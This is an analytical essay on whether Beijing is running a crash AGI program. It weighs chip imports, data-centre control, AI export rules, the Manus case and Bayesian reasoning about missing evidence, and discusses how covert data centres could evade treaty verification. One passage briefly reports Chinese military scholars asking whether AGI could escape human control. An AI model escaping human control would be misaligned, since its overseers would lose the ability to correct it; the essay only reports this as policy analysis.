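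The test has become harder to apply since November. Nvidia said on the 17th that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related products there in one quarter. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that the company didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Low imports could now be Nvidia's doing, so the best sign to watch is what Beijing does with the chips already in Hong Kong.

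Beijing's treatment of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, could also be informative. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of them, at a total list price of over $35 billion. If Beijing lets them in freely, fear of backdoors will be a poor explanation for keeping out the H200s.

### Control of the data centres

Chinese policy has moved further from a state takeover of data centres since Chan wrote. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 encourages organisations to use public cloud services, which DigiChina interprets as an effort to move them onto large platforms such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. A state think tank puts China's cloud utilisation at about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. If the effort works, it will fill private data centres with ordinary customers, whom the state would have to displace to use the same machines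 for training.

But a crash program might not need a takeover, so a better sign would be who decides what the data centres are used for. During the Manhattan Project, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, while the government decided what they should make. Beijing could likewise leave Alibaba in charge of its data centres and tell it which models to train. A takeover could also happen without a crash program, for example if state companies bought half-empty data centres from bankrupt owners.

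The Chinese state has gained some influence over AI companies. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and that its valuation depends on an expectation that the state will underwrite it. Central and local governments also want shares in other start-ups. Founders who plan to expand abroad often resist, because state ownership makes foreign customers suspicious. A government running a crash program would probably override their objections. So far, the shareholdings look like industrial policy or hedging, since they would make it easier to give orders later.

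State direction seems to go further in chipmaking. In the same collection, Paul Triolo expects the government to work with Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and other designers to allocate new capacity for advanced chips. This is closer to what we would expect under a crash program for chips, although a ministry might also allocate a scarce product during an ordinary shortage.

### From open models to export licences

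Chan's test on open models has become the hardest to interpret. In July 2026, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described a month of meetings between officials and AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The commerce ministry led the talks, which covered possible limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, whether open or closed. Officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who could fund start-ups. They had not settled the scope of any limits, which might apply only to future models.

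Other officials sounded as supportive of openness as before. Later that month, the industry ministry announced that downloads of Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). In August, Graylin reported that laboratory leaders told him they faced no government pressure to close their models. He offered three explanations: the laboratories didn't yet know about the policy, officials disagreed about it, or the planned restrictions were narrower than a general move to closed models.

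The draft rules that followed on 16 October support the idea that the restrictions are fairly narrow. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of banned and restricted exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export the weights or private technology of a model that met any one of three conditions:

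- Its computation came to at least 10²⁶ operations. The largest Chinese training runs so far are about a fifth of that.
- It had at least two trillion parameters, as four Chinese models already did.
- It ranked in the world's top ten on some measure, which could be performance, safety or even how much people use it.

China's proposed AI export controls have generous exceptions. They would not cover technology that is already public, and the government promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces.

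Most of this is still a proposal. The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a draft. A requirement that exporters of the listed technologies register with the ministry before exporting took effect at once, though Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says that which activities they must register is still unsettled. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing is collecting data to help it decide what to license.

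Then in November, Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This is exactly the kind of change Chan's test is meant to detect, but Alibaba may have had its own reasons. Laboratory leaders had told Graylin in the summer that Alibaba's more closed approach to some models was a business decision, and keeping the weights private makes it easier to charge for access. Z.ai, which had also attended the government's meetings, published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August after security reviews.

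China often restricts exports of technologies it is strong in. The October draft also covers 12 solar technologies and five biomedical ones. In 2020, Beijing added algorithms to the same catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it was sold. The ministry says it now wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure, and the bans on exporting certain hacking tools fit that explanation. Washington also restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June.

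The openness of Chinese models in February 2026 was weaker evidence against a crash program than Chan suggested. A developer that is behind loses little by publishing its models, so even a government running a crash program might have left them open at that stage. Closing them would become more valuable if China took the lead. If Beijing closed the models to foreigners while making Chinese laboratories share them with each other, that would be far stronger evidence of a crash program than closing them to everyone.

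### What Beijing did with Manus

In the Manus case, Beijing overrode an AI company's founders despite some harm to its own interests. Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China but moved its headquarters to Singapore in July 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for about $2 billion. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *메타, 마누스 인수 최종 무산···중국 ‘AI 기술 유출 우려’에 끝내 제동* reports that China's commerce ministry began reviewing the following month whether the sale counted as a technology export. In April, the state planning agency prohibited the deal after a security review.

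CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* cites a Financial Times report from before the ban that China had restricted two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country. The October draft would require exporters to register any change that puts Chinese technology under a foreign owner, which would turn the Manus case into a general rule. ChinaTalk concludes that moving a company abroad would no longer take it out of Beijing's reach.

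It is hard to see how blocking Manus's sale to Meta brought AGI any closer, though it has presumably made other founders and foreign investors warier of Chinese start-ups. If Beijing had been in a hurry to build AGI, it would probably have put Manus's engineers to work elsewhere, perhaps at a national laboratory or on another company's model. Instead, Manus went back to developing agents as an independent company. In September, China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) described its ownership as unresolved, amid discussion of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

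Governments also block foreign takeovers in strategic industries where they have no crash program. For example, Trump stopped Broadcom from buying the American chip designer Qualcomm in 2018. The Manus decision is good evidence that Beijing considers AI strategic, but that would also be true if it were pursuing industrial policy or hedging. The decision would be stronger evidence of a crash program if officials had told the company what to work on afterward.

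### Five further signs

Chan's tests could miss a program that worked through private companies and kept training abroad. The definition of a crash program suggests five more signs, but analysts have not tried them as tests. CSET's watchboard has looser versions of two of them, and one of the five extends Chan's test on chips.

**Compute moves from paying customers to training.** This would sacrifice revenue and adoption, so it would be strong evidence against ordinary industrial policy and against hedging. A company in a commercial race might do it voluntarily to finish a model before a rival. To rule that out, an analyst would need evidence of an official order, or of several companies with different finances cutting back service within the same few weeks. Customers would notice higher prices and tighter usage limits, and listed companies would report weak cloud sales even as they installed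 more chips.

If providers kept adding customers during a chip shortage, with official encouragement, that would be evidence against a crash program. This is roughly what has been happening. Graylin calls foreign demand for running Chinese models the industry's growth engine, and officials are steering Chinese organisations onto the cloud. The July guidance reserved some Nvidia chips for training but left Chinese chips for serving customers.

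**Rival laboratories have to share staff and methods.** This sign best separates a crash program from a commercial race, because companies don't willingly give their best ideas to competitors. In a crash program for chips, the sharing would be among chipmakers and their suppliers, as it apparently has been in the lithography project. An analyst could look for researchers from several companies moving to one institute while their employers kept paying them, or for unpublished techniques appearing in several companies' models at once. Investors in listed companies would probably complain.

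Methods also spread without a crash program, because Chinese laboratories publish a great deal, companies poach each other's staff, and the number of competing models is shrinking. Graylin saw far fewer models at the 2026 conference than the more than 100 shown a year earlier, which he attributes to consolidation. Continued poaching and price wars between the leading laboratories would be evidence against a crash program.

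**Leading researchers stop publishing at the same time.** In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped carrying research on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Allies were probably working on a bomb. An analyst could follow a fixed list of several hundred Chinese AI researchers and compare how much they publish with how much they published in the same months of earlier years. If researchers at rival companies suddenly stopped publishing, that would be evidence against a policy aimed only at adopting AI. It would be weaker evidence against a commercial race, since companies often stop publishing to protect their ideas.

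The October rules have weakened this sign. Lawyers may now tell companies to publish less until it is clear what counts as an export, which would reduce publication across the industry whether or not there is a crash program. The Straits Times also reports that China has extended travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms, so absences from foreign conferences are hard to interpret too. If the researchers kept publishing their main training methods, that would be modest evidence against a crash program.

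**AI takes priority over chip self-reliance.** Chan's test concerns one Nvidia product, but it can be extended to any conflict between these two aims. Beijing might approve large chip imports while Chinese chipmakers had unsold stock, or let laboratories ignore a target for domestic content. Either would help to distinguish a crash AGI program from a crash chip program or an industrial policy that favours self-reliance. Customs records, chipmakers' accounts and procurement rules could provide evidence. However, Beijing might also admit foreign chips as a concession in trade talks, or because domestic factories had fallen behind on orders. Keeping useful foreign chips out when domestic ones can't replace them, as in Hong Kong, counts against a crash AGI program.

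**Normal budget rules stop applying.** A government in a hurry might pay for training clusters without tenders, exempt the spending from debt limits or stop asking provinces to contribute. Budget reports, bond issues and later audits would show some of this. These exceptions would separate a crash program from ordinary industrial policy and from a commercial race if the money went to frontier training. If it went to chip factories, they would support the chip hypothesis instead. Unusual financing alone proves little, since China issued one trillion yuan of special treasury bonds in 2020 because of the pandemic and could do something similar to stimulate the economy.

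The budget evidence so far also points away from a crash program, since Beijing is trying to curb wasteful spending on local data centres.

### Ranking the signs

The table ranks the signs by how strongly each would point to a crash AGI program. The ranking is a judgment and gives most weight to signs that companies would be unlikely to produce by themselves.

| Rank | Sign | Hypotheses it would count against | What its absence is worth | Evidence in late 2026 |
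|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The state makes rival AI laboratories share staff and methods | All four rivals, especially a commercial race | Moderate | Companies are still competing and consolidating |
| 2 | Officials move compute from paying customers to training | All four rivals | Moderate | Companies are looking for more customers |
| 3 | AI takes priority over chip self-reliance | Chip crash program, industrial policy | High, but lower if firms can train abroad | About 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong |
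| 4 | Budget rules stop applying to frontier training | Industrial policy, commercial race | Low, since companies can pay | Planners are trying to curb waste |
| 5 | The state takes over private data centres | Commercial race | Low, since orders would be enough | Officials are sending customers to private clouds |
| 6 | Researchers at rival companies stop publishing together | Industrial policy | Low | Export rules have made this harder to read |
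| 7 | Leading laboratories stop releasing weights | Very little without other signs | Low while China is behind | Mixed, with licences proposed |

If Beijing admitted the H200s, that would be weaker evidence of a crash program than an order to share research, because it might admit them for the sake of a trade deal. Yet its refusal to admit them is probably the most useful evidence available now. The signs near the bottom are still worth tracking in combination. If Alibaba and its main rivals all closed their models and then began using each other's unpublished methods, their actions would be much harder to explain as separate business decisions.

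### Writing down the readings in advance

Chan published his tests before most of these events, which makes his argument easier to check than most. But he didn't say how large a change would count, so neither believers in a Chinese sprint nor skeptics have to change their minds. Believers can call the October draft the shift toward closed models that Chan described, and skeptics can point to the automatic licences.

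A more precise entry for the chips might have three parts, again with invented numbers:

- If Beijing admits more than 300,000 of the chips in Hong Kong by June 2027, while domestic chipmakers have unsold stock and without a trade concession from Washington, the analyst will treat this as four times as likely under a crash AGI program as under industrial policy.
- If it admits fewer than 50,000, the analyst will treat this as half as likely under a crash AGI program.
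- If Nvidia sells the chips elsewhere or Washington withdraws permission, the test is void.

The last part matters because of Nvidia's decision in November. Without that part, an analyst could keep treating low imports as evidence of Beijing's priorities after Beijing no longer had a choice.

The final export catalogue gives analysts another chance to distinguish a crash AGI program from ordinary industrial policy and from hedging. Under ordinary industrial policy, we would expect the commerce ministry to approve most open releases and block the few it considered dangerous. Under hedging, it would register the leading laboratories but seldom refuse a licence. Under a crash AGI program, it would block open releases from all the leading laboratories, and officials would give those laboratories access to each other's unreleased models. Chan and Johnson should try to agree on the wording of these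 predictions before the ministry publishes its final text, since each would quickly spot loopholes in the other's version.

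## Secrecy and the meaning of missing evidence

One objection to relying on public evidence is that a government serious about AGI would hide its effort, so the evidence can't show that there isn't one. This objection would remain even if Chan and Johnson agreed on how to read every export licence. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who warned of a perpetual strategic disadvantage, came close to this view in May 2025, when he said he assumed that China's "best is behind the curtain" and that Americans should assume so "at all times" (Washington Times, 2025).

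The reply is partly right. Someone who searched American government documents for an atomic bomb project in 1943 would have found nothing, and would have been wrong to feel reassured. But a person who always assumes that the best is hidden has no reason to look, because nothing they found could change their mind.

### When silence is evidence

Finding nothing counts against a program only if a real program would probably have left something for the search to find. Let *d* be the probability that a search finds signs of a program if there is one, and *f* the probability that it finds similar signs if there isn't (the false-alarm rate). When the search finds nothing, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is

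(1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*).

The table starts from a 5% probability of a program and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Chance of detecting a real program | Estimate after finding nothing | Estimate after finding something |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 30% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 21% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, the search is worthless because it is equally likely to raise an alarm whether or not a program exists. Reading State Council documents to find a covert program is close to this case. People who believe in a secret program are therefore right that finding no mention of one in the AI+ Opinions proves little about whether it exists.

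However, finding something and finding nothing can't both be evidence for a program. The 5% in the first row is the average of the two possible updated estimates, weighted by their probabilities: a 13.5% chance of moving to 30% and an 86.5% chance of moving to 1.2%. An analyst whose estimate would rise either way should have started with a higher one.

A sudden silence, like the one that alerted Flyorov, is different because it breaks a known pattern. An analyst who expects a program to cause such a silence should list it as a sign in advance.

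Repeated searches add less evidence when they rely on the same source. If five independent searches, each with a 20% chance of detecting a hidden program, all found nothing, the estimated probability that one exists would fall from 5% to about 1.7%. But if all five used the same satellites, it would fall less, because a site that escaped the first search would probably escape the rest.

### What a covert program could hide

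The best public research on *d* comes from people who study how to enforce a future AI treaty, since a country could evade one by training models at a secret site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance and puts those aimed at covert projects in a separate group.

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data centre has to be before each method of finding it stops working (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). They measured size in H100s, Nvidia chips that are about as fast as the H200 but have less memory. They concluded that outsiders can mostly detect a site with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts (MW), if nobody is trying to hide it.

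A site of that size is easiest to detect by its cooling equipment. The site fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers that normally serve much bigger buildings. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container.

The 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis. In it, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Recognising a data centre in a photograph is easier than finding one in a country the size of China. Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centres from public sources, warns that some will be too obscure to appear in news or databases, and that many sites are smaller than 100 MW, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.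 An analyst should therefore assume that a real search would miss some sites well above 10 MW.

Deliberate concealment makes the search harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten say that 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 of them.

A hidden site in that range could produce a model as large as today's Chinese models. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take about two months to match the largest known Chinese training run, which used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. But the site would struggle to support a whole crash program, which would need far more than one such run because it would also need computing power for experiments, failed attempts and several approaches at once.

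Chip records don't settle the matter either. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying an owner, and a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would need only about a tenth of those. Even less is known about where the chips are, since the data centres Epoch AI had identified held only 15% of the world total.

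Power use is harder to hide at large scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. It also notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state could generate that much away from the grid. The state could also hide the demand by putting the chips beside an aluminium smelter, which may use several times as much electricity. Chips' energy efficiency is also improving by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the computing power that needs 130 MW today would need about 12 MW in five years, although China would benefit less if it couldn't get the best chips.

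Underwater data centres seem like an ideal place to hide chips, and only the Chinese company Highlander runs them commercially. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could train a frontier model this way. They found that power and cooling would be manageable, and that satellites would probably not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water.

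A data center in a sealed capsule on the seabed would be hard to repair. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and technicians couldn't reach into a capsule to replace a cable. The state would need a lot of spare equipment and would have to accept delays, even though the program exists to save time. Construction would also attract attention, because only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues think an underground site or one disguised as ordinary industry is more likely.

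Staff may also leak. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls people the leakiest part of any security project and says the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 of them at its peak. But DeepSeek built R1 with a few hundred. A secret AI laboratory could be small enough for its researchers to disappear with little notice, although many more people, such as builders, electricians and chip suppliers, would know something about it. The CSET database of Chinese AI scientists would be a good place to start looking for missing researchers, if someone kept it up to date. But a state could hide their absence by having them keep publishing minor papers.

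Procurement records are useful because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests checking the records of companies that supply these parts, alongside satellite images, social media and inspections. It says these methods would struggle to detect a well-hidden site with strong security.

Some procurement signs are poor evidence even when they appear. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, one American report predicted that waiting times for Chinese-made generators and transformers would "lengthen mysteriously" as Beijing diverted them to its own facilities. The report deserves credit for naming the sign in advance, but American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and that demand can easily explain longer waits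 for transformers.

A state could run a covert project in publicly known data centres and hide only what the chips were doing. Satellite images would not reveal this, but a drop in the computing capacity left for companies might. Chinese companies are already short of good chips and would notice if the state took a large share of them. At a crash program's scale, the state would therefore find it easier to hide what the chips were for than to hide that it had taken them.

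None of this gives a single figure for *d*. Koopmanschap and Barten say that it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could find by combining every method. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that international nuclear safeguards aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material. With *d* at 90%, finding nothing would lower a 5% estimate to 0.6%. Analysts watching Chinese AI shouldn't draw such a strong conclusion from finding nothing, because they lack the treaties, site access and records of declared material that nuclear inspectors have.

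### Two views of a hidden Chinese program

Chan considered the possibility of a secret program in his February 2026 essay, but argued that Beijing was hardly treating AGI as a secret. A think tank under the industry ministry had just published a report discussing it, Chongqing had an institute for general AI, and a university in Hefei had opened an AGI research centre. If officials wanted to hide their interest, he reasoned, they would probably stop company founders from using the term so often in public.

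This argument conflicts with Chan's claim, in the same essay, that official documents seem to use the Chinese term to mean general-purpose AI. If so, their open use of it doesn't show whether Beijing would hide an interest in AGI. The founders' use of the term is better evidence, because several of them clearly mean human-level intelligence. Even so, a government with a covert program might let them keep using it, since a sudden ban would alarm foreign analysts who follow Chinese AI.

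Suppose such open talk would continue in 80% of cases with a covert program and 95% of cases without one. These figures are invented but seem reasonable. Under them, continued open talk would lower the estimate from 5% to about 4.2%, which slightly supports Chan.

Chan's argument also doesn't cover the defence sector, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that he could not see into. Sceptics should take this limit seriously, because a classified military project is what the believers have in mind. When a researcher cannot look somewhere, *d* for that place is close to zero, so not finding a program there should hardly change anyone's estimate.

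The Chinese military's public writing provides limited evidence. In January 2025, its newspaper, PLA Daily, published an article by two scholars at the National Defence University who wrote that AGI must be treated as a priority in future operations. They also discussed whether it could trigger arms races or escape human control. The article shows that people who train senior commanders were thinking of AGI as more than a useful tool, but not that anyone was building it. The military's later public discussion was mostly about practical uses of existing AI.

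In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council proposes that a huge military complex under construction near Beijing could conceal a data centre campus as well as a command centre. He acknowledges that his own non-specialist review found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities, but adds that a government committed to a covert AGI program would try to hide them.

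Concealment makes a lack of evidence less informative, but it doesn't turn that lack into support for the theory. The case for an AGI campus therefore still depends on how likely one thought it was before looking, and the complex has an obvious military purpose without an AGI campus.

### The aluminium tubes

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies made a much more damaging mistake about missing evidence. They concluded in a national estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. They warned in the same estimate that they were "seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" because Baghdad was working hard to deceive them. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear program.

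A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb investigated the failure and published its *Report to the President* in 2005. The commission traced the nuclear mistake mainly to Iraq's attempts to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely meant for rockets, because Iraq already made an 81-millimetre rocket with tubes of the same alloy and size.

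Analysts needed to ask how likely Iraq was to order the tubes if it had no centrifuge program, not just whether it could make them work in a centrifuge, which it perhaps could. Iraq's rocket factory needed such tubes anyway, so the order was quite likely even without a centrifuge program and should have changed the odds that one existed very little. The Army's specialists in foreign conventional weapons made this harder to see by wrongly advising that the tubes were unlikely to be for rockets.

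The commission also found that analysts started from the belief that Iraq possessed banned weapons, attributed the lack of direct evidence to deception, and in effect required proof that the weapons didn't exist. When American satellites began photographing suspected chemical sites more often, which raised *f*, analysts mistook the extra sightings for extra activity.

Their suspicion was reasonable at first because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program from inspectors before the 1991 Gulf War, and until 1995 it denied having had an offensive biological weapons program. This history justified a higher prior and a lower *d*. It meant that missing evidence should count less against the existence of the weapons, but it could not make missing evidence count in favour of it.

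The missing evidence also became more informative when inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. They could visit suspected sites and interview staff, which made a large nuclear program much harder to hide. In March 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived program, and no sign that the tubes were for anything but rockets. This deserved far more weight than the lack of evidence during the previous four years, when no inspectors were in the country.

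A large order of electrical transformers for a Chinese military base could easily be misread as evidence of a crash AGI program, much as Iraq's aluminium tubes were misread as evidence of a nuclear weapons program. The transformers would work in an AI data centre, but also in a radar station, a command bunker or a chip factory.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

An analyst can also go badly wrong in the other direction, as the Soviet case shows. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its work on biological weapons. Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, which looked from outside like a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) reports that the effort came to employ tens of thousands of people.

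In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a weapons plant, and the US government raised the matter publicly in 1980. But some respected scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. Meselson later led a team that visited the city and showed, in 1994, that on a single day most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the facility.

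Western governments learned the program's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992. American intelligence had been right to suspect a violation but had missed most of the program for more than 15 years.

This is strong evidence that a large staff does not guarantee a leak. A closed state kept tens of thousands of people quiet for years, and the decisive evidence came from one man who left. The case also shows how useful a civilian cover can be. A factory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons, and a data centre that serves chatbots looks much like one that trains AGI.

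A covert AGI program would probably be easier to find than a biological weapons program of the same scale, because it would need enormous amounts of electricity and chips from a few foreign companies. Still, analysts who can't see into the Chinese military shouldn't assume they would have heard about one by now.

### Saying beforehand what secrecy forbids

An analyst can take the hypothesis of a covert program seriously and still keep it testable by stating, before looking for evidence, what the hypothesis rules out. This requires specifying a minimum size for the program, a date by which it would have left traces, who will look for those traces, and an estimate of how likely they are to find them.

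Webster's suggestion could be tested if it were made specific, for example by claiming that Beijing Military City would house at least 100,000 H100s by the end of 2027. The chips could be underground, but the site would still need roughly 130 to 200 MW of electricity and a way to remove the same amount of heat. The claim would be wrong if the finished complex had only enough power and cooling for a command centre. Specialists could decide in advance how much a command centre would need, then check satellite images as construction progressed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check on permits and company statements.

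If the specialists found nothing, a believer might answer that the real site was smaller or somewhere else. That could be true, but the believer should have given those possibilities their own share of the prior. Suppose the original 5% was made up of 3% for a large covert program, which a search would detect 80% of the time, and 2% for a small one, which it would detect 20% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, finding nothing would lower the probability of the large program to about 0.7% and that of the small one to about 1.8%. The small program would then be the more likely of the two, but still less likely than before the search, so the believer can't simply transfer the large program's lost probability to it.

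Sceptics have to follow the same rule. They should say before the search which discoveries they would accept as evidence of a program, and they should leave their estimate almost unchanged for any place that nobody has been able to examine. They should therefore still consider a small classified project possible in the Chinese defence sector. The Pentagon's committee would have good reason to look for one, because Congress asked it about any pursuit of AGI. But a project that used too few chips to leave other users short would not be a crash program.

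## Checking the assumptions behind each reading

Most of the tests so far, including the search for hidden data centres, assume that a crash AGI program would need a great many chips. That is probably right, but some prominent Chinese scientists expect intelligence to come from machines that learn in the physical world, and a program built on their ideas could look quite different from the outside. Both readings of Chinese policy depend on assumptions like this one, which people seldom write down.

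### The key-assumptions check

Intelligence analysts have a procedure for finding such assumptions, which they call the key-assumptions check. It comes from the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009). *Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary, gives four steps:

1. Write down the current judgment where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgment to hold.
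3. Ask why each premise must be true, and whether it holds under all conditions.
4. Keep only the premises that the judgment can't do without, and work out what information would overturn each one.

The standard example is the Washington sniper case of 2002. Investigators assumed that the sniper was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. A credible witness had reported a white van, but the suburbs had more than 70,000 white vans. The sniper turned out to be a Black man who had an accomplice and drove a blue Chevrolet. Checking the five assumptions separately would have shown that some were much safer than others.

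Analysts often finish by sorting the premises into three groups. Solid premises have good evidence, conditional ones hold only in some circumstances, and unsupported ones have little evidence. IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check* credits this step to a 2015 book by Beebe and Pherson. Product on Purpose's *Key Assumptions Check / Assumption Mapping* advises keeping the unsupported premises on the list as key uncertainties to investigate.

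Small doubts about several premises add up quickly. If an argument needs five independent premises and each is 80% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 33%. If any of them is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be right for some other reason.

The case for checking assumptions rests mostly on common sense. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found little or no evidence on whether any technique corrects the bias it targets, and none of the experiments they listed tested an assumptions check. The closest technique tested was devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the group's view. Academic studies found that it sometimes left people more confident in what they already believed. Artner and colleagues also note that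 an assumptions check is hard to study because it may not be visible in the finished paper.

### Writing out the two judgments

A question's wording can contain an assumption. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) gives the example of asking whether Taiwan's government will collapse "when" China launches rockets at the island. "Who is winning the race to AGI?" has the same fault because it assumes that both countries are racing.

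The believers hold that the Chinese state has made AGI an aim and puts it ahead of its other aims. Johnson defends only the first of these claims. The believers' case depends on what a Chinese term means and on what Beijing thinks it would gain by building AGI first. The sceptics hold that Beijing wants AI mainly for the economy, is not rushing to build AGI, and would be behaving differently if it were. They need to separate company founders from the state and to know how a state racing to build AGI would treat its models. Both sides rely on published plans and on chips.

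### What 通用人工智能 means

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. In April 2023, the Politburo, in a meeting led by Xi, told officials to take its development seriously, according to the meeting's readout. People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, then published an article explaining the term. Chan cites this article as evidence that the Politburo meant general AI rather than specialised AI, which can only do particular tasks.

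The article supports him less than he suggests. Its author wrote that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can generalise as a person does, recalling related experience to solve new problems creatively. That is close to what American companies mean by AGI, which they too usually define by contrast with AI built for one task. But the author's example was a system that combines text, images and speech, which developers were already building in 2023. A reader could fairly conclude either that the Politburo meant human-level AI or that it just meant something like a better ChatGPT.

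The 2026 Five-Year Plan is stronger evidence for the AGI reading, though the English version makes it look stronger than it is. The translation ChinaTalk quotes has "Artificial General Intelligence" in one sentence and "general-purpose large models" in the next, but the Chinese uses the same adjective, 通用, in both. The verb is a better clue, because the planners want to "explore pathways" toward 通用人工智能, which would be an odd way to describe general-purpose models that Chinese companies already sell.

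The Defense Intelligence Agency tells analysts who use foreign-language sources to ask who translated them and whether the translator knows the subject. On this question, analysts should also ask whether the translator had already taken a side. Chinese speakers can make clear that they mean AGI when they want to. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng used the English letters "AGI" in a 2024 interview, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu specified that he meant human-level general cognitive abilities.

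The premise that the term refers to AGI in official documents is therefore fairly safe for the 2026 plan but doubtful for the 2017 plan and Beijing's municipal measures. A ministry could resolve the ambiguity by defining the term in a funding guide.

### Published plans as a guide to priorities

Johnson relies on what the plans include and Chan on what they leave out, so both assume that published plans reveal priorities. The assumption is solid for adoption, because officials have to take the targets seriously.

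It is much weaker for research, because laboratories can pursue AGI under another name. ChinaTalk reports that state-backed laboratories have been interpreting the AI+ initiative creatively to justify work aimed at AGI. In September 2025, one of these laboratories, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, described a system that trains on records of its own tool use. The institute said the system had also discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute presented this research in terms of AI agents and the state's adoption targets.

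American laboratories would call this an attempt at recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, but it didn't mention recursive self-improvement either. A search of Chinese announcements for that phrase would have missed both cases. However, they are poor evidence of a crash program, because software companies everywhere want to automate coding and the institute was apparently describing its own interests in the state's language.

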